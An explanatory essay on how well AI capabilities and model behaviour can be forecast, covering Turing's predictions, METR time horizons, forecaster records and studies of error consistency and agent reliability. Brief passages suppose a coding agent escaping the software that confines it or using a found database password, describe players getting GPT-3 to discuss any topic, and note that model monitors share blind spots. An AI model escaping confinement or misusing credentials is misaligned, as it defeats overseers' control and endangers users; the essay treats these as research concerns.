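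Accurately forecasting a model's abilities doesn't guarantee that we can predict how it will behave. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss almost exactly, but nobody could tell from that prediction how GPT-4 would reply to a teenager asking about diets. Similarly, we could know that next year's coding agent would be able to find the customer database's password without knowing whether the agent would use it.

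The two kinds of unpredictability are easy to confuse because the same word covers both. Ganguli and colleagues use "unpredictable" for abilities that appear abruptly and also for the outputs of a finished model, though they discuss the two separately. Claims of predictability can cause the same confusion. An article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports Schaeffer's findings under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". Even if every jump in ability were an artefact of scoring, people would only be better able to predict what such a system could do, not which outputs it would produce.

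Graphs of emergence are also much easier to produce than evidence about how models behave. Researchers can score every model on a benchmark and plot the results, which makes the jump easy to see.

Abilities can also surprise people long after training has finished. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3, whose players found that the right inputs would get it to discuss any topic. The model hadn't grown; it had been able to do this all along, and the game's makers had in effect released all of GPT-3 without meaning to.

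A new ability makes old observations less useful for predicting how a model will behave. Suppose a company's coding agent has never read a file outside its folder in a million runs. If it didn't know how to get out, those runs show very little about what it would choose to do if it could. Once a larger version can find a flaw in the software that confines it, the company has to start its observations over.

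## How well has the growth of capability been forecast?

A company can forecast its next model's capabilities from smaller models it has already trained. Other forecasters try to predict what the best models will be able to do by a certain year, without knowing who will build them or how. Turing made one of the first forecasts of this kind.

### Turing's two dates

In the 1950 paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to programme a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play the imitation game well. He expected that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions.

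Nobody had such a program in 2000. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman persuaded 33% of the judges at an event in London, but it was pretending to be a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in a second language, which excused many of its odd answers. Jones and Bergen ran a fairer test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each interrogator chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike personality, interrogators picked it as the person 73% of the time. By that test, Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late. His threshold was also fairly low, since interrogators picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

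Computers had the storage Turing forecast by the date he gave. His 10⁹ binary digits are 125 megabytes, less than the disk space of an ordinary home computer in 2000. But people still lacked the program, and the programs that eventually worked were far bigger than he expected. Meta's Llama 3.1, which interrogators picked as the human 56% of the time, has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6,500 times the storage Turing allowed.

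In the 1952 radio discussion, Newman suggested it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Turing agreed and said at least a hundred years. If the five-minute chats of 2025 count as passing, his first date, 2000, was 25 years too early, and his second, 2052 or later, was at least 27 years too late. They may not count for the second forecast, because Turing didn't mention a five-minute limit in 1952, and a longer interrogation would be harder to pass.

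Turing predicted how often a machine would win the imitation game but did not predict what it would say, so his forecast is compatible with his remark, a few pages later, that machines often surprised him.

### Measuring models by human working time

Forecasters need a measure that lasts for years, but most benchmarks become obsolete sooner. Models go from failing a test to acing it, and then researchers write a harder test whose scores aren't comparable. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that nobody can forecast future models' scores on tests that don't exist yet.

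METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, gets round this by measuring difficulty in human working time. For its original study it combined three sets of mostly software tasks. The easiest take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest keep an expert busy for about eight hours. METR times skilled people on the tasks, has each model attempt them, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In its simplest form the curve is

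*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, and *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time, so *h* is called its 50% time horizon. If *h* is 12 hours and *k* is 1, the model would succeed on 92% of one-hour tasks, 80% of three-hour tasks and 33% of 24-hour tasks. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works.

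*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates for five models. The sixth estimate comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please).

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
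| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | about 16 hours |

Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling every 4.7 months. The growth rate has changed over time, although forecasters like the measure because few things in technology grow so regularly for so long. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Starting from a horizon of one hour, a forecaster would expect 11 hours after two years if they assumed a doubling time of 210 days, and 42 hours if they assumed 135.

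Equal steps on METR's graph may also not be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are nearly as hard for the AIs as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 is at the start of the easy stretch and o1 is at the end. If Fithian is right, the progress since o1 has been more impressive than it looks on the graph, and a forecaster who extended the trend from the easy stretch could have been right about the later horizons partly by luck.

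### One scale for many benchmarks

The research organisation Epoch AI takes a different approach. Its Epoch Capabilities Index estimates models' ability and benchmarks' difficulty together, as *Agent psychometrics* does for agents and tasks. A model with ability *C* should get a score of about

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where *a* says how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose *D* is 160 and *a* is 0.1. A model at 150 would score 27% and a model at 174 would score 80%. Two models that share no benchmarks can still be compared if other models link them.

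Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, which was above the trend. The previous record was 169, and a five-point gain would have taken about four months at the earlier rate.

Anthropic's unreleased models also seem to have improved faster than the old trend. METR spent 11 weeks investigating the company's research and used Anthropic's own version of the index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute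 was not the cause. Extrapolating the earlier trend would have predicted about half of Anthropic's actual progress over that period.

### How the forecasters did

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The general public and superforecasters did worst, although superforecasters have the best record of predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that someone who expected whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

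| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
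| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected faster progress than most forecasters on both benchmarks. He did better on the horizon, predicting 6 hours by the end of 2026. He and most other forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

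He gives two main reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If a model's odds of solving a problem rise sevenfold every year, a score of 2% becomes 12.5%, then 50%, then 87.5%. A forecaster who has seen only the first two scores and adds the same number of points each year expects 23% and then 34%.

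Five forecasts that are all too low are weaker evidence than five separate mistakes would be, because anyone who underestimated the overall rate of progress would have been too low on every question that depends on it. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts then became more accurate.

The forecasts about mathematics are harder to excuse this way. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by December 2027. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026. Todd had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. He misjudged what the next ability would require, and a better estimate of the growth rate might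 not have fixed that.

Other forecasters have overestimated progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent public predictions and had settled five of them by August. Four failed because they were too optimistic, including the predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth, that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came true. The sample may overrepresent optimistic forecasts, because the site picks the most prominent predictions and those of modest progress usually get less attention.

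Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had also found some arguments for very fast progress in 2025 fairly compelling. Such progress might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August, when GPT-5's horizon was about three hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 8 hours six months later.

### The forecast that moved four times

The AI Futures Project, a research group, has published enough revisions to its forecasts to show how unstable a careful forecast can be. The series began with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for this, but their median date was somewhat later. A forecaster might, for example, give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still put a 60% chance on it happening after 2027.

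In December 2025 the group changed its forecast to later dates. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, as saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and that his forecast was now around 2030.

The group changed direction within four months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. He also cut the horizon he thought such an AI would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. This requirement is separate from the trend, so even a perfect forecast of the horizon would not give a date for such an AI without a judgment about what horizon is enough.

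By August the group had become dissatisfied with extrapolating horizons, partly for this reason. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. Their forecast dates became slightly earlier, and they felt "somewhat more confident".

After METR published its investigation of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They all now think that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of this happening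 before 2029.

Something with a 4% chance happens one time in 25, but the authors concluded that their model was wrong and looked for the reasons. Their surprise also depends on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up at Anthropic of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

Still, the original scenario, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared to a Netflix thriller, has held up well. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described, making it one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at. It underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

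### Can people forecast the growth of capability?

There is a good case that the growth of capability can be forecast. Todd predicted in March 2025 that four sources of progress, including larger training runs and better scaffolding for agents, would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, has grown roughly exponentially since GPT-2. Someone who assumed in 2023 that it would keep doubling would have foreseen today's coding agents better than most experts did.

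But a regular trend doesn't give a reliable date. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, and how quickly developers were gaining access to computing power, counting better algorithms as extra computing power. Dividing the first estimate by the second gave a date for such an AI. Most of the assumptions that critics attacked turned out to be right, but the forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late.

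A small error in the estimated growth rate of effective compute can shift a forecast by a decade. Suppose training needs 10¹² times as much effective compute as developers have today. If effective compute grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, they will reach that amount in 30 years. If it grows by 0.6, they will reach it in 20.

The newest models' capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR can estimate a model's horizon only if the model fails enough of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. In February 2026, METR estimated that model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, so at four months per doubling, the uncertainty about an existing model equaled about 15 months of progress. METR has since added much longer tasks, but the title of its latest results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are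 improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the problem remains.

These records are too short to show whether forecasts have improved or worsened as models became more capable. Todd's forecasts improved during 2025, while the AI Futures Project had its biggest surprise in November 2026, soon after improving its methods. Forecasting may get harder because AI now contributes to its own development. When people did all the research, a forecaster who misjudged the models of the time started from the wrong point but could still predict the rate of progress correctly. If better models speed up research, the same mistake also makes the predicted rate wrong.

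Forecasting a capability too late can do more harm than forecasting it too early. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, warn that capabilities often emerge sooner than experts expect, so safety measures lag behind. A company that prepares for a dangerous ability two years early has wasted some money, but one that didn't expect it until 2054 may have prepared nothing.

### Which tasks come next?

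A trend in an average is little help in predicting performance on any particular task. Second Thoughts gives an example from before chatbots. Someone who studied the scores on a speech recognition test in 2013 could have estimated the 2015 scores fairly well, but could not have known that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

The same is true inside a single company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete staff research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But success varied widely by type of task, so the average is a poor guide to any one type. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

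The 46% figure also implies a horizon of roughly two to four hours on real research, while METR's tasks gave about 16 hours that year. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data like this that the famous graphs greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is growing. METR's original tasks were unusually tidy. METR acknowledged, as Witkin's *Against the METR graph* notes, that a computer could score every task, that none involved working with other agents, and that few penalized mistakes. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* adds that succeeding half the time is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work. These criticisms are mostly about the level of capability the graphs show, but OpenAI's agents still doubled their success rate in seven months.

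People can make a rough guess about which tasks will improve first. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it often can in coding and mathematics, where models have improved most. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has also tried tasks that need judgement. METR's staff didn't consider any of the new AI tests that models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's index.

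A forecaster using that rule of thumb in 2024 would have expected more progress in mathematics than in philosophy, but couldn't have used it to predict that the Riemann hypothesis would be settled before a model could design a test that METR wanted to use.

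## Do more capable models fail in more predictable ways?

Users have to decide which tasks to trust a model with, so it matters a great deal whether they can predict which ones it will fail. If a bookkeeper's AI agent gets a tenth of the invoices wrong, and they are always the foreign ones, the bookkeeper can do those by hand. But if it gets a different tenth wrong every month, the bookkeeper has to check them all.

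### What people expect a model to get wrong

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that how hard people find a task was a poor guide to whether the language models of the time would get it right, although people tend to assume the two match. Larger models trained to follow instructions still made mistakes on tasks that people find easy. They also declined fewer questions than earlier models, so they more often gave a wrong answer where an earlier model would have given none.

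Those models are now several generations old, and their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. But people can still misjudge where a more capable model will fail. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?*, studied how people generalise after seeing a model get a question right or wrong. They found that when the stakes are high, a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it. For example, someone who has seen a weak model fail at simple sums won't ask it to do their taxes, but if a stronger model does the sums perfectly, they may trust it with their taxes and get wrong answers.

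These studies are about people who predict a model's behavior from impressions. Someone who runs the model many times and records the results can predict it better, provided its mistakes follow a pattern.

### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that don't

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* whether models' mistakes become more consistent or more random as the models become more capable. They wanted to know whether future AI is more likely to steadily pursue a wrong goal or to be a "hot mess" that acts erratically without pursuing any goal.

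They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts. Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around their own average:

error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, calculated for a set of questions as the total variance divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, where the model makes exactly the same mistakes every time, to 1, where its average answer is right and all the error comes from variation between its answers.

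On coding tasks, the researchers scored each automated test as 1 if the agent's code passed it and 0 if it failed. If the code passes a test in a share *p* of the runs, the average score is *p* and the ideal score is 1, so bias² is (1 − *p*)². The variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and the two add up to an error of 1 − *p*. The incoherence for a single test is the variance divided by the error, which equals *p*, the pass rate.

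| Runs that pass the test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

An agent that passes 90% of the time makes a fifth as many errors as one that passes half the time. Its incoherence is much higher, but it is easier to predict. The average squared error of the best possible forecast is the variance, *p*(1 − *p*), which came to 0.21 for a system that succeeds at random 70% of the time. It falls from 0.25 in the first row to 0.09 in the second.

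Variance measures how hard it is to predict the next attempt, while incoherence measures what share of the remaining error is random. Hägele and colleagues point out that a model's incoherence can rise while its error falls. A model that has become "more incoherent" may therefore have become more predictable, though a reader could easily conclude the opposite.

### Longer reasoning and more scattered mistakes

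The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. The tasks included multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. On GPQA and MMLU, they also varied the sample questions shown before the real one, using ten sets with three answers each. The variance on those two tests therefore includes sensitivity to the sample questions as well as chance.

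They then sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them. For every model and type of task, mistakes were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. On a safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost every time it was asked, though the researchers chose this example because it was one of the most variable.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the result. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer answers were more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Coding runs with more actions showed the same pattern.

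Even this doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the scatter, because a model might write more when it has run into trouble. Raising the models' reasoning budgets improved accuracy, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. So although an unusually long chain of thought is a sign that the model might answer differently next time, these results give little support to Sutskever's claim that more reasoning makes a system more unpredictable.

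To study the effect of model size, the researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer mistakes in every group. As the models grew, their incoherence fell on the easiest questions and rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate in all groups, but variance shrank much more slowly on the hardest questions. Google's Gemma 3 models showed the same pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models showed no rise in incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions.

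The paper has two further pieces of evidence about size and intelligence, both weaker. In the first, the researchers trained small networks with 47,000 to 5 million weights to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. But these networks always chose the most likely token, so the scatter came from their different starting points rather than from random sampling. A network that always stopped slightly short of the bottom could count as scattered if it approached from every side, even though it would be easy to predict where it would stop.

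The second is a survey of 15 people. Four of them listed 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent set of goals explained each one's behaviour. The entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The survey measures impressions, and people may know more about the contradictions of a government than about those of a beetle.

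### How much of the result is arithmetic?

For a single test, incoherence rises automatically with the pass rate. This effect can't explain the results for longer reasoning, because models made more mistakes on the questions they reasoned about longest, and a lower pass rate would by itself have reduced incoherence.

Incoherence depends on how the errors are distributed over the tests. Suppose one agent passes 90 out of 100 tests every time and fails the other ten every time. Its error is 0.1 and its incoherence is 0. Another agent passes each of the 100 tests in 70% of runs, so its error is 0.3 and its incoherence is 0.7. The tasks with long reasoning seem to have had more errors like the second agent's, which vary from run to run.

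The arithmetic matters more for the results on model size. The main multiple-choice results use a measure based on the logarithms of probabilities. If a model answers with a single letter, the other options get a probability of zero. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers replaced zeros with 10⁻¹². A wrong answer then adds about 27.6 to the error, and a right answer adds almost nothing.

Suppose a model gives the right letter in 40% of attempts and the same wrong letter in the other 60%. Its error is 0.6 × 27.6 = 16.6. To calculate the bias, the method averages the logarithms of the probabilities across attempts, then converts the averages back into probabilities that add up to 1. The bias is 5.5, so the incoherence is 0.67. If a larger model gives the right letter 60% of the time and the same wrong letter the other 40%, its error is 11.1, but its bias is only about 0.004, so its incoherence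 is more than 0.999. The larger model makes a third fewer mistakes, but nearly all of its error counts as random because the right answer is now the most common one.

We would therefore expect incoherence to rise on the hardest questions once models start to get some of them right. On easy questions, a large model may be right every time except on a few that it always gets wrong, so its incoherence falls. Some of those apparent errors could be due to mistakes in the answer key. The paper assumes that the key has none, but if it did, a perfect model would be marked wrong on those questions every time, and its entire measured error would count as bias.

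Hägele and colleagues got similar results with a measure based on the Brier score. That measure avoids the extreme jump near 50%, but the incoherence it gives still rises with the success rate on a single question. If the model's wrong answers are always the same letter, the incoherence again equals *p*.

### Which kind of mistake is worse?

People can often reduce random mistakes by repeating the task. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged the probabilities it gave in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For the example system that succeeds 70% of the time, bias² is 0.09 and variance is 0.21. Averaging four attempts would cut the variance to about 0.05 and the incoherence from 0.7 to 0.37.

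Combining attempts works only if someone can do it before any of them takes effect. Once an agent has emailed the wrong customer, averaging that email with three better ones can't undo the mistake. Repeating the task also doesn't correct consistent mistakes, though a record of past runs will reveal them.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failure will probably look more like an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their experiments provide only limited evidence for this, because most tasks had an agreed right answer and they believe training had rewarded roughly what people wanted. They accept that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error could dominate as models improve, because the other sources of error would shrink.

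A consistent mistake is also different from a consistent goal. A model that always gets the same chemistry question wrong probably has a misconception, while a burglar can try a different window every night and still have the same goal. So this paper doesn't contradict *Utility Engineering*, which found that the stated preferences of more capable models are more coherent.

### Running the same task five times

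*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The agents were built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require skills such as searching the web and reading files. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the paper used only the other 26.

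The agents attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Twelve measures cover four areas: consistency, robustness to changes such as rephrased instructions, how well the agents' stated confidence predicts success, and safety. The overall reliability score averages the first three areas and leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy. In the results published on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, averaged over both benchmarks, the least accurate agent scored 17% for accuracy and 0.69 for reliability, while the most accurate scored 80% and 0.85. The comparison is a little unfair to the newer models because an agent that fails five tasks out of six can still get 0.69 for reliability, which leaves that score much less room to rise.

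In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that slower progress isn't necessarily slow. A straight line through their results at the time would have reached perfect reliability in three years. But they don't expect progress to be linear, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

Outcome consistency is the measure closest to predictability. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share *p* of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². Over five runs, five successes or five failures score 1, a four-one split scores 0.36, and a three-two split scores 0.04. The formula equals 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), so consistency falls as the variance described earlier rises. The first version of the paper mistakenly gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. The team corrected the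 formula after four readers pointed out the error.

This table compares an early Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, with two recent OpenAI models. The scores come from the tracker and its pages for GAIA, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | GAIA | 13% | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
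| GPT-5.2 | GAIA | 33% | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 63% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | τ-bench | 21% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 80% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

On GAIA, accuracy nearly doubled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, but consistency hardly changed. Claude 3 Haiku was more consistent than either because it nearly always failed.

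Of the 15 agents, the least consistent (0.55) had an accuracy of 50%. The four most consistent (0.81 to 0.87) were also the four most accurate, but the fifth most consistent was Claude 3 Haiku, the least accurate. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of small models and found that the result was hardest to forecast when about half the copies succeeded. As agents improve on a fixed set of tasks, their results can become less predictable and then more predictable.

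Rabanser and colleagues report that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. Some of the small models' consistency may just come from failing the same tasks every time. Consistency mostly rose or fell steadily from GAIA's easy tasks to its hard ones, although the researchers had thought it might be lowest on medium-difficulty tasks. The steady trends would make sense if harder tasks bring a strong agent's success rate closer to half and a weak agent's closer to zero.

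The order of the agents' actions was harder to predict than the mix. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for using a similar mix of actions from run to run, but 0.53 for taking them in a similar order. Claude 3 Haiku's scores were slightly higher, at 0.78 and 0.55. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 scored much higher than Claude 3 Haiku on both measures.

One objection to measuring reliability separately from accuracy is that better models will become reliable anyway, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only at the limit of perfect accuracy, and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. In their blog post, they estimate that an agent working alone where the stakes are high would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped being a separate concern.

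### Does the agent know when it has failed?

If an agent could tell when it had probably failed, its user would know which results to check. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent how confident it was, on a scale from 0 to 100. They grouped tasks with similar stated confidence and measured the gap between each group's average confidence and its success rate. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap. If an agent says 90% on ten tasks and completes six of them, the gap is 0.3 and the score is 0.7.

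Calibration has generally improved in recent models. Higher accuracy could explain part of this. An agent that always says 80% is badly calibrated if it succeeds 20% of the time and perfectly calibrated if it succeeds 80% of the time, though it is no better at judging its own work in the second case. But GPT-5.2 scored 0.81 for calibration on GAIA with an accuracy of only 33%. Its average stated confidence can't have been more than about 52%, so its score must reflect lower confidence rather than higher accuracy.

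An agent that completes 63% of its tasks and reports 63% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but gives its user no idea which results to check. Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence separates successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Discrimination has generally improved in newer models on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models have got worse. Even on τ-bench, most agents' confidence was no better than chance for deciding which results to accept, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

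The published scores also let us compare three ways of forecasting whether an agent will succeed. The first is to always use the agent's average success rate on the benchmark, *A*, which gives an average squared error of *A*(1 − *A*). The second is to use the agent's own stated confidence. The third is to use the agent's success rate in five earlier runs of the same task, which gives an expected squared error on a sixth run of about 0.375 × (1 − *C*), where *C* is the outcome consistency.

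| Model and benchmark | Average success rate | Agent's own confidence | Five earlier runs of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.2, GAIA | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

A forecaster who relied on Claude 3 Haiku's confidence would have done far worse than one who ignored it. Relying on GPT-5.5's confidence would have worked about as well as always quoting the average, and slightly better on GAIA. In every row, the forecaster who uses the five earlier runs does best. For that forecaster, GPT-5.5 is harder to predict than Claude 3 Haiku on GAIA and slightly easier on τ-bench. The newer models are much more predictable on both benchmarks only for the forecaster who trusts the agent's confidence.

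The agents also gave their confidence only after finishing the task. That can help a user decide whether to accept an answer, but it comes too late to stop an agent from issuing the wrong refund.

People may still be able to predict what kind of mistake to guard against. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach of the rules for every model. Breaches also became much rarer, with Claude 3 Haiku keeping to the rules in 36% of tasks and GPT-5.5 in 94%, according to an AI model that checked the records.

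### Predicting failure from the task

Few users will run every task five times before they trust an agent with it, so they need to predict its failures from the task itself. There is good evidence that this is often possible. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated questions by how much they demand of abilities such as reasoning and specialist knowledge, then used a model's results to estimate how much of each ability it has. By comparing the two, they could predict whether the model would get a particular question right, including questions from benchmarks their predictor hadn't seen.

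Zhou was also the first author of the 2024 paper that found models failing at tasks people consider easy. The two findings are compatible because a question can look easy to a person and still demand something a model lacks. Ratings of what the question demands can therefore predict a model's performance even when a person's sense of difficulty does not.

Ratings are the same for every attempt at a task, so they can't show which attempts will fail. Srinivasan and colleagues' predictors did no better than chance at identifying those attempts.

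Hägele and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Kim, Garg and others, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which found that larger models tend to share more of their mistakes, even when different companies built them. A user with a record of one model's failures can therefore predict some of another's. But companies also use models to check other models' work, and a model that makes the same mistakes as the one it checks is likely to miss them.

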